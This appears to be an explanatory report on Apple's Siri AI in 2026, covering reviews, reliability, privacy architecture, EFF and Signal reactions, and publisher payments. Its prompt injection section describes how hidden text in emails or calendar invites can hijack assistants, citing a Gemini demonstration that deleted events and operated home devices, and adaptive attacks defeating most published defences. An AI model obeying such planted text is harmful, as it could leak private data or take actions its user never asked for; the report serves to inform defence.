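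Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* tested Siri AI with requests from the original Siri demonstration, which its author had also tried on Apple's version in 2018. When he asked what was happening at the weekend, the 2018 version treated this as a question about the news and ended up offering a web search. Siri AI showed his calendar and mentioned an event from a marketing email, but described it only as "a ticketed show" until he asked what it was. It then handled "How about San Francisco?" correctly and gave him directions home when he said "Take me drunk I'm home".

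### Comparisons with Gemini in everyday use

Several reviewers compared Siri AI and Gemini without a fixed list of tasks. *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (Bhutani, 2026) reports a test of the June version for Android Authority, a site about Google's Android system. Siri AI was better at finding personal information, and the two were about even at understanding what was on the screen.

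A month after release, a colleague, Singh (2026), wrote in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* that he had expected Gemini to win easily because of Google's long head start. Instead, he found that Siri AI fitted into his routine more naturally, while Gemini still felt disconnected from the other apps on his phone. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* also favoured Apple. These verdicts carry some weight because an Android site has little reason to flatter Siri, though a surprising result also attracts readers.

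Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* disagreed. Its reviewer, who had relied on Gemini on Android phones for over a year, found a test version of Siri AI less capable than Gemini and too limited to Apple's own apps.

These results are compatible because they depend heavily on which apps the reviewer uses. Siri AI has a great deal to search if someone keeps everything in Apple's Mail, Messages and Calendar, but very little if they mainly use Gmail, which Gemini can search directly. Stern was even considering switching to Apple's Mail app to give Siri AI more to search. Singh's praise for its links to outside apps is harder to reconcile with the New York Times's finding, a month earlier, that Gmail and WhatsApp did not work with it, though other apps may have mattered more to him.

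There is less evidence of how Siri AI compares with ChatGPT in everyday use. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* tested Siri AI on five tasks normally given to ChatGPT's voice mode and reported that it did them surprisingly well.

### Slow responses

Slowness is the best documented fault, because people who otherwise liked the released version complained of it independently. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called Siri "*really* capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant. Moren also noticed delays.

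The most detailed complaints come from *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), by a technology podcaster who uses Siri on long walks. She found controlling devices at home to be one of the worst problems. She opens her garage door by speaking to her watch as she nears the house. With the old Siri, the door began to open within a few seconds. Siri AI often missed the command unless she held down the watch's button for a full second after speaking, and then took 5 to 10 seconds to pass it on.

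The change in design probably explains much of this, because even "pause" may now have to go through a language model, possibly on a server, instead of straight to a fixed command. The extra step is useful for answering a question about a relative's flight, but not for pausing a song. On the watch, the connection to the iPhone may add to the delay.

### Wrong answers and missed items

Reviewers documented individual mistakes well, but their reports don't show how often Siri AI makes them. Some were plain factual errors, such as the old subway fare and the wrong date in Jones's test. *Siri AI Hands On* found that Siri AI misidentified a location. The error in Pogue's vending machine example was subtler. The machine existed and was close by, but Siri AI hadn't accounted for whether he could reach it.

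Missed items may be more troublesome, because the user often can't tell that Siri AI has missed something. Pogue knew that his photo with Cook existed and tried again. But someone who asks whether a parcel has shipped may believe Siri AI when it says there is no such email, even though the message is in Gmail, where Siri AI never looked.

An unfinished index can have the same effect. Engadget reported that an iPhone could take several days to index its contents after the update, and the phone used for *Siri AI Hands On* took a little over a week. Apple suggested leaving the phone on its charger for longer to speed up indexing. People who tried Siri AI on the first day and gave up may therefore have seen it perform worse than it would have once indexing finished.

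### Failed actions and software conflicts

Podfeet also reported intermittent failures. Siri AI usually created reminders for her, but sometimes told her to unlock her iPhone first, even though she was wearing her unlocked watch. She could find no pattern. Apple sets an unlocking rule for each type of action, so similar requests may have triggered actions with different rules, but she had no way to check.

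It also sent most of her Telegram messages but had recently begun to refuse some, saying that it couldn't send a telegram. She wondered whether it had confused the app with Western Union's old telegrams. If Telegram lacked support for Siri AI, every request would have failed, so the occasional refusals suggest that the model sometimes misread the request or chose the wrong action. This kind of fault is new for Siri users. The old version failed often, but usually at the same things, so people learned what to avoid.

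On her Mac, Siri AI seemed to interfere with TextExpander, a program that replaces a short code with longer text. When she opened Siri AI with its keyboard shortcut and typed a code there, the Mac pasted whatever she had last copied. She was almost certain that Apple was to blame, but neither company had confirmed it.

Another Mac bug sometimes made the windows of unrelated apps appear when a user opened an old conversation in the Siri app. A second user reproduced the problem, and podfeet reported it to Apple. It had stopped by 30 October, when she was using macOS 27.2, but in the post reporting this she still complained about the garage door, the reminders and Telegram.

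RedShark News reported that users of the early test versions had complained on forums about slow results, misunderstood requests, and disappearing queries and conversations. Some of these problems were normal for unfinished software, but the slowness, at least, continued after release.

### Why requests with several steps fail more often

A newsletter from Sparky Media Inc describes testing longer requests on a summer version of Siri AI. The writer asked it to find the email about some shirts he had ordered, without naming the shop. It found the receipt, from the outdoor retailer REI, and put all the purchase details into a note when he asked. When he told it to set a reminder for the following weekend and add a link to a note, it created the reminder but didn't add the link. A few of his other requests stalled completely.

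As in Apple's 2024 demonstration, one bad step can spoil the result. As an illustration, suppose that each step works 95 percent of the time and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of a failure at another. The chance that five steps all work is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77 percent. None of the figures below are measurements of Siri AI:

| Success rate per step | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
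|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

If Siri gets each step right 95 percent of the time, a one-step request fails one time in 20, and a five-step request fails more than one time in five. To get five-step requests right 95 percent of the time, Apple would have to cut the errors at each step by about four-fifths.

Real requests don't follow the formula exactly. An assistant that checks its own work can recover from some mistakes. If Siri AI caught and corrected half of its errors, the 77 percent would rise to 88. The user can also step in, as Pogue did when he rephrased his request for a photo. But a mistake can also go unnoticed and carry through to the end.

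The calculation also helps explain why the reviews were so favourable. Most of the successes they describe needed one search and one answer, such as finding a hotel number or the date of a party. Even on Pogue's busy day, few requests required Siri AI to find something in one app and use it in another.

One manager said the features Apple delayed in March 2025 worked only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. Willison (2025), a software developer, considered that failure rate unacceptable for a consumer product and suspected that using small models on the phone made reliable results much harder to achieve. If each request had five steps, these figures would mean that 92 to 96 percent of individual steps worked.

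## Siri AI's access to messages, email and photos, and the privacy dispute

Reviewers liked Siri AI best when it found something in their own messages, email or photos. It can do this because Apple gave it access to data that the company had spent years walling off, as Scientific American noted in June. After release the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that users could not easily limit this access. In November the messaging app Signal began blocking it.

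Nobody seems to have published evidence that staff at Apple or Google have read a Siri AI user's data. The harder problems are that Siri AI can read messages whose senders never agreed to this, and that an attacker may be able to mislead it with text hidden in an email.

### What Siri AI reads and what leaves the phone

Siri AI can search messages, email, photos and whatever other apps add to Spotlight. Since the October update, iOS 27.2, it can also search data such as photos attached to messages, the attendees of calendar events, voicemails, and Safari's history and Reading List, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (anoni.net community, 2026). Siri AI can recall its past conversations with the user as well.

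Onscreen awareness also covers content that Siri AI can't search. Just before release, Siri AI couldn't access WhatsApp messages, PYMNTS reported in *Early Apple Siri AI Can't Read Gmail or WhatsApp Messages*. But if the user opened a chat and asked about it, Siri AI could presumably read the part on the screen.

The phone searches its own index, so the search reveals nothing to Apple. In the earlier example of texting Sam a flight time, the phone would send part of the mother's email to Private Cloud Compute only if a server model had to process it.

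In *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that the access may be less invasive than it sounds. Siri AI can search a whole mailbox without copying it to a server. But nothing on the screen shows the user which requests stay on the phone.

Users can see which requests left their device if they turn on a log called the Apple Intelligence Report in the privacy settings. It lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those that began on a watch, and requests sent to extensions such as ChatGPT. Users can export the log as a file. In its description of the log, Apple doesn't say whether it separates requests handled on Apple's machines from those handled on Google's.

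Questions about current events instead go through Apple's web search, which has its own privacy terms. For some lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a phone fetch a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it fetched. Apple's example is fetching a ready-made emoji that suits a phrase the user often types.

### What Apple keeps

| Data | Where it is | How long it lasts |
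|---|---|---|
| Search index | The device | While the content remains in the index |
| Content of a server request | Private Cloud Compute | Until the server has returned the answer |
| Size and duration of a server request, and the feature used | Apple | Not stated |
| Siri AI conversations | The device and iCloud | Forever, one year or 30 days, as the user chooses |
| Interactions the user agrees to share | Apple | Not stated in the prompt |

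Apple says the technical details in the third row contain nothing from the request or the answer, and that it doesn't link them to the user's account.

Conversations are the largest record that Siri AI creates. They sync through iCloud with end-to-end encryption, so only the user's devices can read them, according to what appears to be a Verge article reposted by techyes (2026). By default, they are kept forever. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* calls this an unnecessary liability and recommends using the Keep Conversations setting to delete older ones automatically. If the encryption works as described, someone who gets hold of an unlocked device, such as a partner or a thief, is a much greater risk than Apple.

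The old Siri has a worse default for transcripts of requests. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, Apple may keep them for up to two years and have a small sample reviewed, even if the user has not agreed to share audio. Apple stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. Those terms predate Siri AI, and it is unclear how far they apply to it. Going back to the old version, now called Siri Classic, gives the assistant less access to the user's data but may leave Apple with more transcripts.

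### The new request to share conversations

People who turn on Siri AI see a screen titled "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". It asks them to let Apple collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models and Siri (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) argues that Apple realistically needs customer data to make Siri AI work well. Training on that data is a change, because Apple had said it trained its 2026 foundation models without users' private data or interactions. But the change is narrower than the headline suggests, since Apple's older terms already allowed it to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition on transcripts.

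Apple also has a more cautious way to learn from users, which MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) described when Apple introduced it. Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to the phones of people who share analytics. Each phone compares the summaries with a sample of its owner's real emails and reports the closest match, with random noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails are realistic without seeing a real one. This can show what people commonly write about, but not how a particular conversation with Siri went wrong, which may be why Apple now asks for the conversations themselves.

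Under the previous sharing setting, only Apple employees could listen to recordings, but other graders might review some of the text, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*. Apple could keep shared translation requests for up to two years, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. The new prompt doesn't repeat these limits.

Apple also doesn't explain what an "interaction" includes. If Siri AI reads out a friend's message and the user has agreed to share text, Apple might receive the friend's words as part of the answer.

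### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

The server has to decrypt an email before a model can answer a question about it. In an ordinary cloud service, the company's administrators could usually read the decrypted data too, and customers rely on a promise that they won't. Apple tried to build servers that give its own staff no way to read the data, and to have each phone check the server's software before sending anything.

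In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains a certificate from each of several servers. The server's hardware signs the certificate, which contains a fingerprint of the software running there.
2. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log of the software Apple has released. Apple can add entries but can't secretly change or remove old ones. If the fingerprint is missing, the phone doesn't send the request to that server.
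3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, and carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the owner.
4. One server decrypts the request in memory, runs the model, encrypts the answer and deletes the data.

Apple calls the last step stateless computation. The server also makes a new encryption key for its storage each time it restarts and doesn't save the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

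Administrators cannot log in remotely to a running server or inspect it with debugging tools. The software reports measurements that Apple specified in advance so that they can check whether the server works. Adding a tool that reads users' data would change the software's fingerprint, and phones would not use the server unless Apple published the altered version in the log, where outsiders could find it.

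The relay and the anonymous credential are meant to stop an attacker from targeting one person. If the system can't tell users apart, an attacker who secretly controls one server in a thousand gets about a thousandth of everyone's requests and can't arrange to receive all the requests of a particular journalist or politician. Apple calls this non-targetability.

These protections are weaker than end-to-end encryption between two people, in which no server has the key. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) makes this the centre of EFF's technical case. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that its operator is not supposed to be able to read. Encryption rests on mathematics, but a TEE also depends on the chip, its firmware and the software around it being free of serious faults.

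### Requests that run on Google's machines

Some Siri AI requests almost certainly run in Google's data centres. Apple doesn't name Siri AI in its statement about those servers, but Apple's model for tasks that use several tools runs there. 9to5Mac reported in June that new Siri requests would run on the device if possible, then on Apple's servers, and on Google's only when necessary. Apple hasn't published what share of requests runs on Google's servers.

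Apple's main assurance is that it still controls the software. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Sebastien Marineau-Mes, an executive on Apple's AI team, as saying that "Apple devices are only allowed to talk to software that's been signed by Apple". Google Cloud says the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. According to 9to5Mac, the contract also bars Google from training its models on Apple customers' requests.

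Apple doesn't make the chips in these servers, so it couldn't simply copy its own design. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The Intel processor encrypts the machine's memory so that Google's other software can't read it, and NVIDIA's graphics processors have a similar mode. For the parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so a forged certificate from one isn't enough. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system.

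The ledger matters because Google's staff have physical access to the servers. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Such an attack could undermine the certificates that a phone relies on. Apple says it doesn't depend on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by people with privileged access. An attacker would also have to get a compromised machine accepted into the fleet, and would then receive only the requests that happened to reach it. Spying on a particular person this way would therefore be difficult, though not impossible.

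In June Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. Apple does not seem to have announced that all the protections were in place before the September release. InfoQ (2026) adds that Apple and Google haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use, so a user can't tell which country's courts could order Google to hand over a machine.

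### What outside researchers have checked

Apple says outside experts can verify its privacy promise at any time, but this offer is not evidence that they have confirmed it. For the original system, Apple released software images, a security guide and tools for running the server software on a Mac, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. For the Google version, it promised to publish all the software and give researchers access to live servers through its bounty programme. It also planned to update the guide later in 2026.

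No independent audit of the Google version seems to have appeared by early December. Researchers can examine the published software, and a phone can confirm that a server reports running it, but neither proves that the software has no faults.

An audit of a comparable system shows some of what can go wrong. Meta built protected servers so that AI could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them, and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the servers before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that broke the privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. One general lesson was that anything the fingerprint leaves out can become a vulnerability. For example, if a server reads its settings from a file outside the fingerprint, an operator could change the server's behaviour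 without changing its certificate.

The audit shows that competent engineers can make mistakes like Meta's, and that a paid audit can find problems an open invitation might not. It doesn't show that Apple made the same mistakes, and Apple's design covers more of the machine than most designs do.

That autumn, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three smaller ones, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected servers. Andrew Miller notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that the sample was small. The episode has no known connection to Apple, but it is a reason to want more than a provider's word that its hardware is secure.

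### The complaints about settings

On 15 September the security researcher Will Dormann (2026) complained, based on his own phone, that iOS 27 had turned Apple Intelligence features back on for people who had disabled them and had removed the single switch for turning them all off. He found some controls under Screen Time, the parental control settings, but couldn't tell whether there were others elsewhere. His complaint was mostly about features other than Siri AI, which still required users to opt in, but it helps explain why people distrusted the settings.

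Three days later, Klosowski (2026) wrote in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that the new Siri was more powerful "at the cost of deeper access". Apple had merged it with Spotlight, so the gesture people used to find an app or a contact now also invoked the assistant. To keep Siri AI out of one app, users had to change several settings. Neither they nor the app's developer could block onscreen awareness, according to the anoni.net community's summary of EFF's advice. Users who wanted to avoid it had to turn Siri AI off.

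Apple added a setting called Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2, six weeks after release. Users open it under Siri in Settings and pick the apps that Siri, Search and suggestions may not use. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, says it meets one of the demands of EFF's Encrypt It Already campaign. Evans (2026), in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri and Search*, suggests using it for sensitive work emails or the plans for a surprise party.

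The setting also covers onscreen awareness, but it can only exclude whole apps. Someone who wants to keep one conversation private has to exclude all of Messages, and then can't ask Siri AI to read or answer any texts while driving. EFF had already accepted that people might lose features this way.

EFF also wants an option to use only the AI features that run on the device, as Samsung has offered on its phones. Apple has no such setting. Someone who manages an organisation's devices asked for one in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. An Apple product manager confirmed that there wasn't one and said organisations could turn off individual features. Apple could probably add the option without much difficulty, since the phone already determines where each request runs. But many requests would then fail or get worse answers, and Apple would have to explain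 why to people who had forgotten they changed the setting.

### Messages from people who never agreed

Excluded Apps protects only the phone on which someone sets it. If five people share a group chat and four exclude the app, the fifth can still ask Siri AI about the conversation, and that person's phone may send everyone's messages to a server without the other four knowing.

EFF argues that AI built into a device should never be able to access encrypted conversations without opt-in consent. This leaves open whose consent is needed. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether users can protect their conversations at all once the people they write to have turned on an assistant.

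Anyone who receives a message can already forward it or photograph the screen, but they know they are sharing it when they do. Someone who asks Siri AI what time dinner is may not realise that the phone has sent part of a friend's message to a data centre. Apple's protections reduce the likely harm, because nobody should be able to read or keep the message there, but the friend still has to trust a system they didn't choose and may never have heard of.

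Europeans still face this problem despite the exclusion of EU iPhones, because a message sent from Berlin to Boston ends up on an American phone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes the same complaint about a ChatGPT feature that reads Apple's Messages on a computer. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the messages stay on the user's computer.

In November, Signal updated its iPhone and Android apps to block Apple's and Google's assistants from reading chats on the screen, Cluley reported. The block is on by default, so every group chat member who updates is protected without having to know about it, which isn't true of Apple's setting. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed it as a useful barrier. Reuter (2026), in the German article *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, considered the problem more fundamental,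 since an app can't guarantee privacy when the operating system is reading its messages.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had argued for months that an assistant that needs access to nearly everything is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, because it can read messages after the phone decrypts them, according to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. She is right that encryption can't protect a message from the phone that displays it, but a phone's software has always handled decrypted text, if only to show it in a notification. The main changes with Siri AI are that some of the text may now leave the phone and that the software can act on it.

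Apple generally answers privacy complaints by saying that nobody, including Apple, can see or keep the data. That addresses the fear of a company snooping, but not the issue of consent between the people in a conversation, which Apple does not seem to have addressed publicly.

### Confusion about Google and about what stays on the phone

Part of the worry about Google rests on the mistaken belief that a trained model sends users' questions back to the company that trained it. Many readers will draw that conclusion from remarks like that of PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster, who wrote that Siri was "renting someone else's brain". Whatever Google contributed to the models, its access to a request depends on who operates the server and what the operator can see. Google isn't involved in most requests, and Apple's safeguards are meant to keep it from seeing the rest.

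Some mistakes also favour Apple. *How private can Apple's new Siri really be?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan news item, attributes to Apple the claim that customers "can request that Siri stay private". Apple offers no such choice for individual requests and claims that all requests are private, wherever they run.

Separate settings control what Siri AI can read and whether a user shares data to train Apple's models. Some people confuse the two, but declining to share data doesn't stop Siri AI from searching the user's messages.

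### Regulators, courts and employers

No privacy regulator or court seems to have acted against Siri AI by early December 2026. The European Commission's dispute with Apple is about competition, although Apple's main argument in that dispute is about privacy and security.

Earlier cases concerned the old Siri's recordings. In January 2025 Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million to settle an American lawsuit by people who said Siri had recorded them without being activated. That October, French prosecutors opened an investigation into how Apple had collected Siri recordings. Both cases help explain why Apple asks users before it collects audio.

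A US military guide to Apple Intelligence, written before Siri AI, accepted that Apple's design protected privacy but still recommended disabling Siri as an extra measure. Siri AI gives cautious employers more reason for concern, because a single request can now include both a work email and a private question.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow only the user's instructions, but training just makes this behavior more likely, and no mechanism enforces it.

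Willison, the software developer who had criticised the reliability of Apple's earlier version, wrote in 2025 that an assistant is dangerous if it can read private data, sees text written by strangers and can send information out. An attacker gains much less if any of the three is missing. Siri AI has all three when it reads an unexpected email and can send a message.

In August 2025 Ben Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this risk in a similar assistant, Google's Gemini, showing that text in a calendar invitation could make it delete events or operate devices in someone's home. They had reported the problem to Google months earlier, and Google added defences.

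*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 such defences from other research papers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time, so a defence that stops known attacks may do little against an attacker who studies it first.

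Better models are harder to trick, but an attacker can easily send ten emails instead of one, which raises the chance that one works. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that in one test of Claude Opus 4.5, then among the hardest models to trick, a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Newer models probably resist better, but Apple has published no comparable figures for the models behind Siri AI.

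This makes the protections outside the model more important. Apple's rules about confirming risky actions and unlocking the phone don't depend on the model detecting an attack. But they don't prevent false answers. If hidden text makes Siri AI give the wrong flight time, there is no risky action to confirm.

Apple also narrowed what Siri AI will read. In the second test version of iOS 27, it told the assistant to refuse requests to summarize a pasted link and not to suggest workarounds, according to KNTS's *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*. Apple gave no reason. The rule keeps out one source of text that an attacker could write, but Siri AI still reads email, messages and search results.

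By early December, nobody seems to have publicly disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Siri AI that Apple then fixed. This is weak evidence of safety, because the assistant had been out for less than three months and researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it. Siri AI could also act in few outside apps. Apple plans to accept apps with custom actions in spring 2027, which will give attackers more targets.

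## Answers from the web and the traffic of publishers

Siri AI answers questions about the wider world by writing a short reply from web pages, and users satisfied with the reply have no need to open those pages. That worries publishers, who earn money from advertising and subscriptions when people visit. Apple announced in November 2026 that it would pay some publishers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many visits publishers have lost or gained because of Siri AI since its release.

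### Where the answers come from

Siri AI uses what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service to answer questions about current events and other facts about the world. Federighi told journalists in June that Apple had built the service over many years, 9to5Mac reported. He ruled out Google Search only as "the foundation of our system", so the service may still use some outside sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) had described the project nine months earlier as an "answer engine" for Siri that Apple might later add to Safari and Spotlight. On the Mac and iPad, Spotlight now gives these answers without the user opening a browser.

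At least some of the material comes from Applebot, Apple's web crawler, which visits web pages and copies their content for a search index. Apple hasn't published the next steps. Systems of this kind usually turn the question into a search, fetch the best-matching pages and put passages from them into the model's prompt. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the software adds links to the pages. If the index returns an outdated page, the answer will be outdated too, which may be why Siri AI gave an old subway fare.

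Apple lists five factors that may affect how it ranks web results: how people have engaged with them, how well a page matches the search, the number and quality of links from other sites, the user's approximate location and the page's design. Apple doesn't say how much each factor counts, whether the same ranking decides which pages the model reads, or how the model chooses between pages with conflicting information.

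The old Siri typically offered a single web result, or often three for news, according to Near Media's *Is Apple's Siri Sherlocking Google Search?*, and people opened one to read more. A search in Safari goes to Google by default and brings up a page of links and advertisements, often with an AI summary at the top. Siri AI writes the answer itself and puts its links in a Sources panel.

### Which links people see

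Lara (2026), who manages search for the office-supply retailer Staples, gives the most detailed account of that panel in *How Siri AI Could Change Search*. He ran eight searches for office products in the June test version. When he asked for the best office chair for tall people, Siri AI recommended expensive models from Herman Miller and Steelcase, but it cited about a dozen review sites and neither manufacturer. When he added that he had $400 to spend, both the chairs and the sources changed.

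Retailers' own pages appeared among the sources only when he named a shop and a product together, as in "standing desks at Staples". A search for "Staples office chairs" produced no written answer, only a map card for the nearest store. So an answer could recommend a product and link to the review site that supplied the facts, but not to the manufacturer. Eight searches by one person can't show how common any of this is, and the software has changed since.

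News questions went worse. Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, tested three of them on 30 November for Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. The answers were reasonable but the links were poor:

| Question | Links Siri AI gave |
|---|---|
| News around Boston | Homepages of the Boston Globe and two local TV stations |
| The day's top news (five stories) | A USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup from DailyAI |
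| The weekend's news | None for its top three stories; a South African news site and a press release for lesser items |

Only one of the seven links led to reporting by a publisher on Apple's list of new partners, and that link went to Yahoo. Apple had announced the partnerships the same day, so the new material may not have been fully connected yet. But Apple also said in the announcement that responses "include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", and the responses about the weekend's biggest stories did not include them. In June, Apple had said only that answers "may" include links.

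### What a publisher can refuse

A publisher can keep a page out of Siri AI's answers without removing it from Apple's search results by adding a "nosnippet" tag to the page's code. Apple has a separate setting for model training, called Applebot-Extended. It is a name that a site can list in robots.txt, the file in which websites tell crawlers what they may copy, and not a second crawler. The table shows the rules as Apple described them in June 2026.

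| Publisher's choice | Apple's search results | Siri AI's answers | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow Applebot-Extended | Listed | Can use the page | Refused |
| Add "nosnippet" | Listed by title only | Refused | Still allowed |
| Mark the page as paywalled | Listed | Refused | Still allowed |
| Disallow Applebot | Removed | Refused | No new copies |

A publisher that wants to stay in search but keep its content out of both answers and training therefore has to use two settings. With the "nosnippet" tag, Apple shows no description under the title, so fewer people may tap on it. A publisher can address the tag to Applebot alone, which leaves its Google listing unchanged. The paywall label applies only to a whole page, so a site can't offer Siri AI the free first paragraphs of an article and withhold the rest.

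The defaults favour Apple. If a site's robots.txt file has rules for Google's crawler but doesn't mention Applebot, Applebot follows Google's rules. A newspaper that blocks unfamiliar crawlers but admits Google's may have let Apple in without realising it. PPC Land points out that this fallback doesn't cover Applebot-Extended, so a site that has never named it has allowed Apple to train on its content.

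Apple doesn't explain whether opting out affects models it has already trained. It also trains on open-source data, which could include copies of the same articles collected by other crawlers.

### The payments to publishers

On 30 November, Apple named 21 publishers and groups as its first partners, including the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, the Guardian, the Washington Post, Condé Nast and South Korea's Chosun Daily. Apple said there were many more, but the New York Times is not among those named. Siri AI can use the partners' archives and current reporting.

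Apple hasn't published the terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Apple was proposing multiyear agreements to pay publishers when it used their content. AI companies more often pay a set fee for broad access, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026). The Journal's sources mentioned a possible nine-figure budget, in a passage quoted in Cult of Mac's *Apple could spend big to give Siri AI better answers*.

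After the announcement, The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* cited two people familiar with the deals, who said the money comes from a pool Apple has set aside. Other outlets put the pool at $100 million or more and reported that publishers can leave, or can bar Apple from training on their articles and still appear in answers. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) collected these reports but couldn't confirm them with Apple or the publishers.

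If the pool is fixed, publishers bear the risk of Siri AI becoming popular. With a $100 million pool, partners would earn 10 cents per use if Siri AI used their articles a billion times, but only 2 cents if it used them five billion times. Apple would pay the same amount in both cases, even though the assistant would answer five times as many questions that might have led to a visit to a publisher's site. Divided equally among the 21 named partners, $100 million would be less than $5 million each, and it is unclear whether that would cover one year or the whole contract. No one has reported what counts as a "use", which could mean a link, a sentence in the answer, or a page that the model retrieved but didn't use in the answer.

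Apple doesn't need an agreement to draw on an ordinary web page. It linked to the Boston Globe, for example, which isn't on the list of partners. A deal probably gives Apple access to archives and to paywalled articles, which it otherwise promises not to use in answers, and some protection from lawsuits.

### What publishers and Apple say

Apple says the deals continue its long-standing support for journalism and will make answers more timely and accurate. CNN said its agreement fitted its strategy of protecting its intellectual property, according to Deadline, which Thesis9 cites. MacRumors notes that some publishers were previously dissatisfied with the terms of Apple News+, Apple's subscription service.

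Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, is more pessimistic about AI answers. Its editorial director, Michelle Manafy, wrote in October that they "consistently reduce clicks to publishers" and that AI services send far too few visits to make up for the loss, as quoted in *DCN InContext* (2026). She was not writing about Apple in particular.

Publishers' best-known legal disputes over AI are with companies other than Apple. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over AI training. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 over its AI summaries, and the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content that December. Two authors, Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson, sued Apple in September 2025, alleging that it trained its models on pirated books. A court could decide that case without considering whether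 Siri AI may summarise a news article.

### Why the effect on visits is hard to measure

Website owners can't easily see what Siri AI does with their pages. Google shows them how often their pages appear in its results, but Apple hadn't described a similar report for Siri AI when Search Engine Journal looked in June. Apple also hadn't said whether visits from Siri AI links would carry a referrer, a label that identifies where a visitor came from. ChatGPT's website passes one, and OpenAI has also added its own tag to citation links since mid-2025, according to SearchPilot's *AI Platform Click Referrer Reference* (2026). Without such a label, a visit from Siri AI would look as if the reader had typed in the address.

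Even a perfect label would count only the visits Siri AI sends, and publishers also want to know how many it prevents. It probably prevented only a small share of visits in the first weeks. Suppose a publisher gets 20 percent of its visits from Google searches on iPhones, a quarter of those iPhones have Siri AI, and their owners move one in ten of these searches to it. If none of the moved searches led to a visit, the publisher would lose 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1, or half of one percent, of its visits.

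Other changes are many times larger. Ziff Davis, an American digital publisher, said its visits from unpaid Google results had fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that people had been losing the habit of going straight to publishers' sites for some time and that AI isn't the root cause. Siri AI also had no single starting date, because Apple let people in through a waiting list until early November and added five languages in late October.

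The EU exclusion helps with some of these problems. A publisher with many readers in both Britain and Ireland could compare iPhone visits from the two countries before and after 14 September, since only British iPhones could get Siri AI. If visits fell further in Britain, Siri AI would be a plausible cause. Large British news sites should already have the data.

### What Google's AI summaries suggest

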